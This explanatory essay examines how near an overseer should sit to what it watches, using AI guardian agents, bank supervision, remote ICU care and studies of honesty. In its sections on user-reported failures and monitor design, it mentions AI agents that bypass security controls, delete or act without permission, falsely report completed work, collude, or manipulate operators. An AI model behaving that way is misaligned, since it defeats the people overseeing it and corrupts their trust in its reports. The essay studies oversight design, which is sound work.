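# How close an overseer should be: placing AI monitors and guardian agents near to or apart from the people they serve

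## What it means for an overseer to be close or distant

An overseer is a person, a team or an AI system that watches for failures and then reports or stops them. Auditors and factory inspectors are overseers, and so is a program that checks the work of an AI agent, which is software that takes actions for someone, such as buying things, sending messages or editing code, rather than only answering questions. An overseer can be close, working beside those it watches every day and reading everything they write, or distant, perhaps visiting once a year with a list of questions. People have long overseen each other in both ways, but AI overseers are new, so much of the evidence about closeness comes from people watching people and applies to machines only by analogy.

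"Close" can refer to where the overseer works, what it may read, how well it knows the people it watches, or who pays it. An argument can easily shift from one of these meanings to another.

### Who watches whom, and for whom

Oversight involves two parties besides the overseer. The overseen is the person, organisation or AI system that the overseer watches, and the people served are those it is there to protect. The two are easy to tell apart in a restaurant inspection, where the inspector watches the kitchen to protect the diners.

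In other cases, the same person can be both the overseen and the person served. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, an explainer from a technology research and advisory firm, suggests that parents could have an AI system check whether a newly licensed teenage driver has arrived safely. The system oversees the teenager and also serves them, though the parents, who chose it and hear from it, benefit too. If a customer instead has one program buy the groceries and a second check that the first does not overspend or buy from a fake shop, the overseen is software and the customer is the person served. The second program will still learn a good deal about the customer from the orders, but it is not there to judge the customer's conduct.

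The drawbacks of watching closely depend on who or what is being watched. Nobody worries much about the shopping program's privacy, but a teenager minds being watched and may leave the phone at a friend's house to avoid it.

"Overseer" is a role, and a program in that role can also be overseen. A security team may, for example, oversee the program that oversees the grocery order. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports that Gartner's analysts want companies to monitor their supervising AI agents in real time and keep tamper-proof logs of them, because a supervising agent can introduce errors of its own.

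### Four kinds of distance

**Physical distance** is how far the overseer is from the people and work it watches. A human overseer might sit at a nearby desk or work a train journey away. For software, physical distance means only where the program runs, on the person's phone or in a data centre. This affects how fast it can respond and how much data has to leave the phone.

**Access** is which records, systems and people the overseer can examine, and how soon. Two overseers with identical records have different access if one reads them live and the other reads them days later. Timing matters because some actions, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, are irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing an agent's actions afterwards, watching and intervening while it acts, and monitoring the whole system continuously. It concludes that reviewing afterwards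 is not enough on its own when irreversible actions leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents that ask permission too late, since a person who hears of an irreversible action after it is done has only been notified and cannot control it.

**Familiarity** is the social closeness that builds up between overseer and overseen through repeated or long contact. An inspector who has eaten lunch with the same foreman for six years has a lot of it. An AI monitor has none in the ordinary sense, but it can accumulate something similar in the form of detailed knowledge about one person. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper about persistent personal AI agents, warns that an agent with a record of when its user is lonely, tired or anxious could choose those moments to influence them. The paper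 does not support this warning with an experiment. The usual worry about familiarity is that it changes the overseer, as it might the inspector, but here the worry is about the risk to the user.

**Organisational independence** is the degree to which those being overseen cannot appoint, pay, dismiss or silence the overseer. A software overseer's independence depends on who chose it, who sets its rules and who can switch it off. An overseer is captured when it drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026), which discusses an AI agent that handles online privacy choices for its user, raises the possibility that vendors' incentives could capture the agent.

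These distances can vary separately, as four overseers show. A resident bank examiner is employed by a public supervisor and works inside one bank all year. A visiting auditor comes from an outside firm to check a company's accounts. A code reviewer is a programmer who reads a colleague's changes before they go into use. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the fourth overseer, an AI monitor that runs as a separate program, follows the messages passing between AI agents, and can flag them, block them or pass them to a human. The three human examples are typical arrangements, and real ones vary by country and firm.

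| Overseer | Physical distance | Access | Familiarity | Organisational independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiner | A desk in the bank | Broad, all year | High, and growing | High: a public authority is the employer |
| Visiting auditor | On site for some weeks | Broad, but mostly after the event | Moderate, if the same auditor returns | Partial: an outside firm, but the client pays it |
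| Code reviewer | The next desk or another continent | The proposed change in full, before it takes effect; often little else | High | Low: same employer, perhaps the same manager |
| AI monitor on all messages | Little meaning beyond where it runs | Every message as it passes; nothing outside the channel | None in the human sense | Whatever its operator makes it |

The examiner and the code reviewer both know the people whose work they check, but the examiner answers to the state, while the code reviewer may answer to the author's own boss. A code reviewer eight time zones away can still see the work sooner than an auditor in the building. The AI monitor has the fullest view of what passes through its channel and isn't acquainted with anyone, but neither fact shows whether it is independent, since the company that sells the agents might also run the monitor.

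The instruction "move the overseer closer" therefore doesn't specify which distance to reduce. A company could give its auditor a live view of the ledger while the auditor stays in their own office, which would change only the auditor's access. In practice, though, the distances affect one another. Someone with a desk in the building gets to know the people at the next desk. An overseer who can see the records only while the overseen stays friendly has lost some independence, even if the contract guarantees it. If designers could set each distance freely, nearly everyone would ask for full access and full independence, but it is difficult to get full access without losing independence.

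### Guardian agents

A guardian agent is an AI system that watches over a person or other AI systems and warns or intervenes. The term spread through Gartner. In October 2024, as the trade site APMdigest reported, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 some 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents to track, oversee or contain what AI agents do. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) sorted guardian agents by use. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what AI systems do, so that a human or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions while the work is going on.

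Gartner's categories for guardian agents are looser than they look. In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer describes a guardian that checks machine translations before they reach the reader. He calls it a protector, although Gartner's own list assigns checking output to reviewers. For questions of distance, it is useful to ask whether a guardian can only report or can also stop something, since one that can stop a payment needs to see it before it goes through.

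Gartner has used "guardian agent" in more than one sense. According to Gartner (2026), the analyst Meghan Hollis told its security conference in June 2026 that the term applies only to an AI tool that supervises other AI agents, and that anything else is a cybersecurity agent, an assistant or just a tool. That definition would exclude the teenage driver example in Gartner's explainer. The wider meaning is more useful here, because an AI system that watches a person raises most of the same problems as one that watches software, and several others.

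Developers can embed a guardian agent in the application it watches or add it afterwards as a stand-alone system, according to Deloitte's *Taking a first step*. An article in The Hacker News (2026), contributed by the security vendor Orchid Security, describes the trade-offs. Modules inside a platform are close to the activity they monitor and can respond at once, but they cover only that platform. Stand-alone platforms gather logs from many places, but many of them are better at observing than at intervening. A third design, the gateway, routes all of the agents' traffic through one checkpoint, but it fails silently when a team bypasses it.

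A guardian embedded in one agent can see less of the system than a monitor placed further away. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that when several AI agents work together, each holds only its own part of the conversation, so a check inside any one of them will miss a threat that exists only between them, such as two agents colluding. A separate monitor on the message flow can see the whole exchange. The logic seems right, but this is an argument about design and doesn't show how many collusions such a monitor would catch.

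An overseer can also be separate software without being independent. The same article in The Hacker News quotes Gartner's first market guide to guardian agents, from February 2026, as saying that companies will need independent guardian layers that work across different suppliers' platforms. Orchid Security sells oversight tools and has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument for it doesn't depend on that interest. A cloud provider can supervise agents inside its own service but loses sight of them once they act through another provider's. There is little practical experience to test this against yet. According to the same guide, most deployments were still prototypes or pilots, and IT Brew reported in March 2026 that, by Gartner's estimate, businesses were spending less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardians.

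### Standing apart, or working alongside

The argument for keeping an overseer distant is that people need to be able to rely on its reports. A report is useful only if it would have been different had things gone wrong. If those being overseen can pay, dismiss or befriend the overseer, it has reasons to write a reassuring report either way, and readers can't tell from the text whether it has done so. Even an honest overseer may soften a report without meaning to. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with large groups of interacting AI agents, asks for several independent bodies with the authority to monitor, investigate and intervene. It also asks for ways to protect human operators from manipulation by the agents they watch. With several bodies, if one becomes too lenient, another may still report the problem.

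But a distant overseer sees only what reaches the record, which the overseen often write. That overseer will miss failures that nobody logged, or that only someone who knows how the work normally goes would recognize, and reads the record too late to prevent any. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview-style account of programmers who use AI agents to write software, found that much of their oversight took place before the agent began. They anticipated its mistakes, configured it to avoid them and revised its plans with it, but did little watching in real time. The study leaves open how many failures they catch this way, but an overseer who arrives at the end can't do any of it. Distance can also be unfair to the overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* discusses the legal scholar Fink's worry that the human overseer required by the European AI Act becomes a "liability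 sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic means of preventing.

Put this way, the two cases hardly contradict each other. The first is about independence and familiarity, and the second is about access, especially its timing. They conflict when an overseer can get that access only by working alongside those it oversees, as an embedded evaluator does (an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems). How often that is necessary, and how much judgement an overseer loses by doing it, are empirical questions.

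### A guardian for an old man's payments

Families who protect older relatives from fraud are a small-scale example of all this. Mitchell reports in *AI is accelerating elder fraud. Their kids are reckoning with the fallout* that victims aged 60 and over made more than 200,000 cybercrime complaints to the FBI in 2025, with losses of nearly $8 billion. One widow lost over $7,000 to callers who claimed to have helped her late husband hide tax evasion. Her son found out too late to recover the money, and now one of her children must approve every transfer she makes. As overseers, her children have excellent access and know her as well as anyone could, but she has given up much of her privacy to them.

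Software is starting to do some of this work. *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Montréal company whose app alerts an older person's family during a scam call. The company says it keeps no recordings or transcripts.

Suppose an elderly man who lives alone has an AI guardian that watches the payments from his bank account for signs of fraud. It can warn him and, depending on how he and his family set it up, might also hold back a payment or tell his daughter. The guardian both serves and oversees him, because it can look for fraud only by monitoring what he spends.

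## Deciding how much the overseer needs to see

The old man's guardian watches his payments, but in a telephone fraud the payment comes near the end, when a caller may already have spent an hour frightening him. Bank records would not show the call or how he behaved during it. A daughter in the next room would have heard half of it, noticed that he was in an odd hurry and asked who was on the line.

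An overseer nearby can pick up early what nobody writes down, and can ask a question and judge the answer. Economists call the unwritten part "soft information". For a bank, it includes the state of the local economy, how good the executives are and how casually the staff treat risk. Hirtle and Kovner (2020) conclude in *Bank Supervision*, a research review, that in theory banks need supervisors partly to enforce the rules and partly to use soft information, which rules alone cannot do.

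Testing whether closeness helps is hard because organisations tend to send their closest overseers where they expect trouble. A closely watched bank may look worse than a neglected one for that reason alone. Bank supervision is useful for studying this because American regulators have sometimes moved supervisors away from banks for reasons that had little to do with those banks.

### When bank supervisors moved away

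The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) does its day-to-day supervision of nationally chartered US banks from more than 60 field offices. Occasionally it closes one, and a more distant office takes over the banks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) used these closures to study how banks behave when their supervisor moves farther away. The affected banks paid out more cash to shareholders, held less capital and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, and their risk of failure rose.

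If the OCC had closed offices because the local banks were changing, we could learn nothing from the closures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), a summary by the same three researchers, explains that the OCC usually merged a small office into a larger neighbour when banking activity near the larger one declined, so the small office's own banks did not prompt the decision. The researchers traced this through three decades of the OCC's internal telephone directories.

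Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) reported the sizes of the effects in an earlier conference version of the work. After a closure, a bank's Tier 1 capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) as a share of its total assets fell by 3.7% relative to unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area. That is a proportion of the ratio, so a bank with capital worth 10% of its assets would drop to about 9.6%. A looser comparison gave a fall of 2.3%. The change appeared about a year after the closure and lasted for more than four years.

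Capital shrank at these banks because they paid the money out. Their dividends grew 10% more than at comparable banks, although that estimate is only just significant by the usual statistical standards, and their write-offs of bad loans did not rise. Failures rose two to three years after the closure, by roughly three to five for every 10,000 bank-quarters (a bank-quarter is one bank observed for three months). That increase is small in absolute terms, and the stricter comparison gives the lower and less certain figure. The 2021 article reports the rise in lending, but its abstract does not give the size.

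Gopalan and colleagues also found that when the OCC opened an office near a bank, the bank built up its capital by about as much as other banks had reduced theirs after a closure. State-chartered banks in the same towns, which the OCC does not supervise, did not react to its closures. These two findings make it hard to attribute the capital reductions to a local downturn that coincided with the closures.

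If distance is what matters, the banks whose supervisors moved furthest away should have changed the most. In their summary, the researchers report a larger effect where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor, but their estimates support this less firmly than the summary suggests. Across all banks, a longer drive made no statistically clear difference. The pattern appears only when the researchers split the banks by size, and then only in some groups.

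The researchers also point out that their main result is odd. Every bank reports its capital to the regulator each quarter, so officials in Washington could see the ratio falling as easily as anyone in a field office. Their explanation is that reported figures don't fully capture how risky a bank's loans are, and that local supervisors, who have a sense of that risk, often require a bank to hold more capital than the legal minimum. On this account, the distant office could see the ratio but lacked the background knowledge that would have given it grounds to object.

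### Later losses, and a second set of closures

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024), in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, studied 11 office closures by the OCC and two other federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. They looked only at community banks, which travelling examiners visit from the nearest office, and compared each affected bank with banks in the same county that were supervised by a different office.

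Affected banks increased their lending by 6–10%, much of it in riskier loans such as those on commercial property. A standard measure of overall risk, which compares a bank's capital and profits with how much its profits vary, worsened by 19–32% of the average. The banks also set aside less money for future loan losses, and did so later. Those that had lost their local office before the financial crisis of 2008–09 entered it with weaker finances, had more bad loans during it and failed more often. Banks took more risk when their supervisors moved further away, which is separate evidence for the driving-time result.

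After adjusting for the extra risk, the researchers found that returns fell at the affected banks. They take this as a sign that nearby supervisors had been giving small banks useful advice. Besides catching wrongdoing, an overseer who is around often enough to be asked for help may prevent some failures.

Both studies include OCC closures from the same years, so they are not fully independent confirmations. Lim and colleagues also could not observe which office supervised each bank, so they assumed it was the nearest one.

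### What the closures leave open

This research measured how banks behaved, not the detection rate, which is the share of real failures that an overseer both notices and reports. Banks may have taken more risk because the distant examiners missed things, because bankers expected them to miss things, or because nobody was dropping in with advice any more. A designer would want to know which, but the data can't separate these explanations.

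A closure changes a bank's examiners as well as its distance from them. The new examiners may have more banks to look after and know less about each. Gopalan and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing banks under the same office, and found that banks with a longer relationship with the closed office reacted less. If losing a familiar examiner were the cause, those banks should have reacted more. But they accept that an office may divide its time unequally among its banks.

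An older episode shows how much the people doing the overseeing can matter. Lim and colleagues, citing a study by Kandrac and Schlusche, describe how a regional overseer of American savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and most of its examiners quit rather than move. The institutions they had overseen became riskier. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports the study's estimate of about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund. These effects shouldn't be attributed to the distance between the two cities, because hardly any examiners were left to do the work.

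The number of hours an overseer spends may matter as much as where it sits. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of supervisors' time to show that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, whatever their absolute size. They compared banks in the top five of their district with banks of the same size elsewhere that were not, and found that the banks with more attention had less volatile earnings and safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is evidence for more supervision, which a designer could provide by giving a distant overseer more time. The finding assumes that the matched banks are otherwise alike, which matching cannot guarantee.

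There is contrary evidence too. When the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest European banks from national authorities in 2014, those banks cut their lending and their leverage, according to two studies that Lim and colleagues discuss. A more distant supervisor seems to have made them more cautious. Lim and colleagues suggest that local knowledge matters less at a large international bank, and that a central supervisor is better placed to stop it exploiting differences between national rules. That sounds plausible, though they offer the explanation after the fact. The American results, in any case, measure only a net effect. Being near may have softened some examiners' judgement (the danger of capture), even though the closures show that these banks were safer on balance with a supervisor nearby.

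"Nearby" in these studies means an hour or so away. In the data of Lim and colleagues, the supervising office was on average about 96 kilometres from the bank before the closure. The studies compare examiners at roughly that distance with examiners further off, so they provide little evidence about placing an examiner inside the bank.

### Remote specialists in intensive care

Those bank supervisors were not randomly assigned to near or distant offices, but medicine offers a randomised test of remote oversight. In the TELESCOPE trial (Pereira and colleagues, JAMA, 2024), researchers randomly assigned 30 Brazilian intensive-care units, with about 17,000 patients, either to carry on as usual or to have a specialist join daily rounds by video and to receive regular feedback on their performance. The remote specialists did not shorten stays in intensive care, which averaged 8.1 days with them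 and 7.1 days without, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did not significantly reduce hospital deaths.

This result is disappointing for remote oversight, but the trial compared a remote specialist with usual care, not with the same specialist at the bedside. The distance might have been the cause, or a specialist's daily advice might change little when a unit is short of staff or equipment, in which case being at the bedside would not have helped more. The trial also measured patients' health rather than the number of errors caught, so its results would not show whether a remote doctor spotted mistakes that the unit then failed to correct.

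Bank supervisors have the same problem of seeing a failure without preventing it. According to *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a set of research slides on modern American bank failures, a bank's closure almost never surprises its supervisors. They commonly take some formal action against a bank that later fails, but rarely the most drastic kind. Better access would not have helped much in those cases. The slides also show that failing banks substantially revised the capital they had first reported, which is a good reason for an overseer not to rely on the first version of a record written by those it oversees.

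### People overseeing AI agents at close range

A programmer who checks an AI agent's code before using it is about as close to the work as an overseer can get. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much such programmers catch. They gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each, with an AI coding agent to write the code. Participants could read and edit everything the agent wrote, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in each task, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

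The researchers had planted faults in four of the six tasks. In two of these, the fault made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The last two of the six tasks had correct code.

Participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the study has results. They fixed 10 out of 36 in the first half of the session and 18 out of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-half results. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

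The participants' average confidence on the silent-fault tasks barely changed, from 4.17 on a five-point scale in the first half to 4.09 in the second. When they failed to fix a silent fault, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, so an organisation would have learned almost nothing by asking them whether the code was all right.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, so the trouble was mostly in what they checked, not laziness. One task asked for a program that kept a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could miss this error, and so could asking the agent to look over its own code. Entering a charge and then a refund of the same amount exposed it, because the total should have come to zero.

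The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the fault in other ways. The largest drop is between the participants who checked anything and those who checked something relevant. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

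Participants who fixed a fault spent a larger share of their time not typing than those who missed it (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking, so counting clicks would be a poor way to measure an overseer's diligence. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1-in-11 result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call it suggestive.

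These were short laboratory exercises, and several participants said little was at stake. Professional programmers working on their own product might take more care, but they would also have far more code to read. More skilled programmers in the study caught more, though frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

### Failures that are hard to notice

The faults people miss may also be the ones they would most want to catch. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from online forums and sorted the complaints into 23 types of failure. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate some of these types for seriousness and for how easy they would be to notice. Across the 23 types, the failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Users thought it both serious and hard to notice when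 an agent bypassed a security control, took a drastic step without asking, or falsely reported its own work. One forum user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

These are users' opinions about how noticeable the failures are, and nobody measured how many the users caught. People may also rate a failure as more serious because they imagine it going unnoticed. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than those who had only imagined it, but this comparison is also open to doubt, because people can't report a failure they never noticed. Only 1 of the 14 people who rated leaks of private information had knowingly experienced one.

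Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue, so the person gets used to saying yes. Because the agent does the work, the person also loses practice in the skills needed to judge it. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce whatever gets approved without much scrutiny, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

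Their position paper draws on older research into automation and early studies of AI use, and the last step in particular is an untested possibility. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan while it acts. The second-half improvement in *Looks Fine to Me* is slight evidence that people can adapt, at least when someone shows them what they missed, which often doesn't happen outside a laboratory.

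Their remedies mostly concern when and how an overseer looks. They suggest having overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions for review instead of interrupting for each one, and planting errors to test whether the overseer still catches them. They warn that measuring overseers like this is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. They also suggest that a guardian agent could watch for signs that the human overseer's attention is fading.

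A guardian agent doesn't get bored, so the argument from fatigue doesn't apply to it directly, but the refund problem does. A program that reads every line of another program's output will still pass the faulty code if it never tests a charge with a refund. By analogy with the banks, an AI monitor misses the soft information that stays outside its channel. For example, a monitor that reads only the messages between agents will miss that the customer changed her mind on the phone.

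### Making a failure-and-sign list

It is better to start from the failures one is worried about and work out what the overseer would have to see to detect each one. Asking how close an overseer should be in general is not very productive.

The first step is to list the possible failures, and people often don't recall them without prompting. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 users to recall a time an agent had let them down, only about half described a specific failure of the kind the study covered, and their answers included just 14 of the 23 types. No one mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. A designer should therefore ask people what they remember, then show them written examples of possible failures and ask which they have experienced.

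Next, for each failure, the designer writes down the earliest sign that would distinguish it from normal operation, and then where an overseer could find that sign. "The code is wrong" is too vague to be a sign. "A charge and an equal refund don't come to zero" is specific enough for someone to look for it. The list might begin like this:

| Failure feared | Earliest useful sign | Where an overseer could find it |
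|---|---|---|
| A fraudster persuades the old man to send his savings | A stranger on the phone urges him to hurry and keep it secret | The call, or a conversation with him; the bank record shows only the payment |
| A small bank's loans go bad | Staff relax their lending standards and can't explain why | Loan files and interviews at the bank, well before the quarterly figures |
| A billing program ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund don't come to zero | A test that the overseer runs; the standard checks pass |
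| An agent reports work it has not done | The report and the file disagree | The file itself, not the agent's summary |
| An agent deletes records without permission | It issues the command to delete | The agent's commands, before they take effect |

Only the second row gives much reason to put a person in the building, though the first might too if the old man would talk to a visitor. The billing program's overseer must be able to run tests but can work from anywhere. For the false report, the overseer needs only read access to the files, and a day's delay may do little harm. To prevent the deletion, the overseer needs a live view and the power to stop the command.

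The list also shows where extra access would be wasted. A complete log of the billing agent's actions would give its overseer much more to read without making the missing refund any easier to spot. For each row, the designer should test whether the overseer recognises a planted example of the sign before relying on it.

Some rows will have nothing in the last column, or something the overseer ought not to see. The old man may reasonably refuse to let software listen to his calls, for example. The designer can then limit the damage, perhaps by having the bank hold any large first payment to a new recipient for a day. Users in the study by Mittal and colleagues similarly proposed cutting back an agent's permissions when it overstepped its authority. If no such limit is practical, the overseer will miss that failure, and the old man and his daughter should know this before they rely on the guardian.

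## Predicting how honest people are with a present, remote or artificial overseer

People often behave differently depending on who is watching, and a list of failures and signs doesn't account for this. Someone who pads an expenses claim on a web form might not do it while talking to the accountant, and a patient who tells his doctor that he drinks two glasses of wine a week might give a computer a higher figure.

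Cheating and disclosure need separate predictions. Someone who pads an expense claim is lying for money, while a patient who lies about their drinking is protecting their reputation. People tend to care more about looking good when another person is present, which discourages both cheating and admitting anything shameful. Replacing the person with software could therefore make people less honest about their expenses and more honest about their drinking.

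### Orders by telephone

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments, most of them at Yale, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the man was an actor who protested as the voltage rose and then went silent.

In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter usually sat a few feet from the participant. In one variation, he explained the task, left the laboratory and gave his orders by telephone. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that only a third as many people then obeyed to the end. He adds that when someone refused to continue, the experimenter could often get them to obey by coming back into the room.

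Some of the people who took orders by telephone also lied. Several gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered and never told him. A few assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Nobody had done this with the experimenter in the room. By leaving, he lost some of his authority and could no longer trust what people told him. These lies were kind because the order was to hurt someone, and an overseer's presence can make people more likely to follow bad instructions as well as good ones.

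The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, 9 of 40 people obeyed fully, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's comparison version, where the experimenter was present. But in a nearly identical variation, where the experimenter left recorded instructions behind, 15 of 40 obeyed fully. The fall would have looked much smaller if Milgram had reported that variation instead. Across 21 variations with 740 people, full obedience was 33% where the experimenter was absent and 46% where he stayed. After adjusting for other differences between the variations, Haslam and colleagues estimated that the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience by about two-thirds.

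Researchers who have gone through Milgram's archive raise more basic doubts. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script in pressing people to continue. It's also unclear how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant to show that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Some of those who seemed obedient may have been playing along. According to an article in Scientific American, however, most participants said they believed in the experiment, and those who obeyed and those who refused reported very similar levels of belief.

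This dispute matters for the telephone result because the experimenter's departure may have changed how real the experiment seemed, as well as how closely people felt watched. It seems safe to conclude that people found it easier to defy and mislead a distant authority. The one-third figure is not a sound basis for expectations about a modern workplace.

### Inferring lies from coin tosses

Most overseers are more worried about people lying for money than about people secretly refusing to hurt someone. Economists often study this kind of lying by asking people to toss a coin in private and paying them for each win they report. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but researchers can estimate how much a group lied by comparing its reported wins with the number expected from a fair coin.

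Suppose each person tosses the coin *n* times, and the group reports an average of *m* wins. Honest people would win about *n*/2 times and lose about *n*/2 times. Any extra wins, *m* − *n*/2, must be losing tosses that people reported as wins, assuming nobody lies to earn less. Dividing the extra wins by the number of losing tosses gives the share misreported:

(*m* − *n*/2) / (*n*/2)

Suppose 50 delivery drivers each toss a coin 20 times and report 13 wins on average. Honest reports would average about 10 wins and 10 losses, so the 3 extra wins mean the drivers misreported about 30% of their losses. We can't tell from the average who lied. Every driver might have lied about three tosses, or 15 might have claimed to win every toss while the rest were honest. A single driver who reported 13 wins might well be telling the truth, because an honest person gets 13 or more about one time in eight,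 but 50 honest drivers would be extremely unlikely to average 13.

### Lying to a person and to a machine

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche used this method with students in Zurich. Their two experiments had 848 participants, 468 of them in the main comparison. Each participant tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every win they reported. The researchers told them in advance that nobody would ask questions about their answers.

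Each participant reported their results by calling an experimenter on Skype with the video off, typing to an experimenter in a chat, calling an automated system that used the experimenters' recorded voices, or filling in an online form.

| How people reported | Was a person there? | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Yes | 7.6% |
| Text chat | Yes | 11.8% |
| Recorded voice | No | 20.2% |
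| Online form | No | 23.4% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on the call. The difference between the call and the chat could be due to chance, so hearing a voice doesn't seem to be what kept people honest. A recorded human voice also did little to reduce cheating.

People who reported to a person were also less likely to claim very high totals. An honest participant has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more wins in ten. Of those who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed a total that high, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were more common than expected by chance, but about equally common in both groups. People were willing to cheat a little in front of someone, as long as the result looked believable.

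Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people were protecting their image rather than avoiding punishment. The experimenters knew every participant's name whichever way they reported, and could not prove that anyone had lied. People who called themselves risk-averse cheated about as much as everyone else, which would be surprising if fear of getting caught were the main restraint. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined taking part and expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recorded voice. Imagined reactions are weaker evidence than behavior, but these support the same conclusion.

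Even in the machine versions, an experimenter welcomed each participant and handled the payments, so people knew that a person was behind the form. Knowing this did little to keep them honest. A company that has software collect expense claims and a person review them later shouldn't assume that the review will have the same effect as a conversation.

Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier studies that compared telephone and computer reports and found no significant difference in honesty. They object that those studies changed two things at once, the presence of a person and the use of speech or text. The objection isn't very convincing, because in their own experiment speech and text gave similar results. On the other hand, they ran the call and the form twice, a year apart, and got almost the same figures both times. I would expect — 

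cautiously — a real effect whose size varies a good deal from one setting to another. The machines were also very simple. A chatbot that holds a fluent conversation might feel more like a person than a recorded voice from 2014 did, and this experiment can't settle whether that would make people more honest.

In the second experiment, 380 new participants reported one set of tosses on a form, then chose whether to report another on the form or by calling a person. Half chose each. Participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed the first time. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could offer customers a choice of channel and audit those who avoid talking to a person. Avoiding a person would be a weak basis for suspicion, because someone who claimed eight wins was only about 11 points more likely to choose the form than someone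 who claimed five, and many honest people dislike phone calls.

### Robots in the room

People can easily forget about a web form, but a machine that sits in the room and looks at them might affect them more like a person would. Three small studies have tested this with robots and found conflicting results.

For *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (2015), Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues had 60 people look briefly at groups of dots on a laptop and report whether there were more on the left or the right. In most rounds, reporting one side paid 10 cents and reporting the other paid 1 cent, whatever the right answer was, though the instructions asked for accuracy. Some participants worked alone, some with an experimenter nearby, and some with a robotic head that glanced around the room. Neither the experimenter nor the robot could see the laptop.

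The researchers measured cheating as the share of answers that were wrong in the participant's favour minus the share that were wrong the other way, which removes honest mistakes. The rate was 0.286 for people who were alone, 0.201 with the experimenter and 0.199 with the robot. The robot seems to have reduced cheating as much as the experimenter did, but the evidence is weak. The difference from people who were alone only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and that depended on combining the experimenter and robot groups and using a lenient one-sided test. A broader comparison of accuracy found no difference between the three conditions. Participants reported feeling less guilty after working beside the robot than beside the experimenter.

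A year later, Forlizzi, Saensukopa and colleagues left a tray of sweets on a table in a university common area with a sign that read "Reserved". They counted how many of the people who looked at the table took something.

| Who was beside the table | People who looked | People who took a snack |
|---|---|---|
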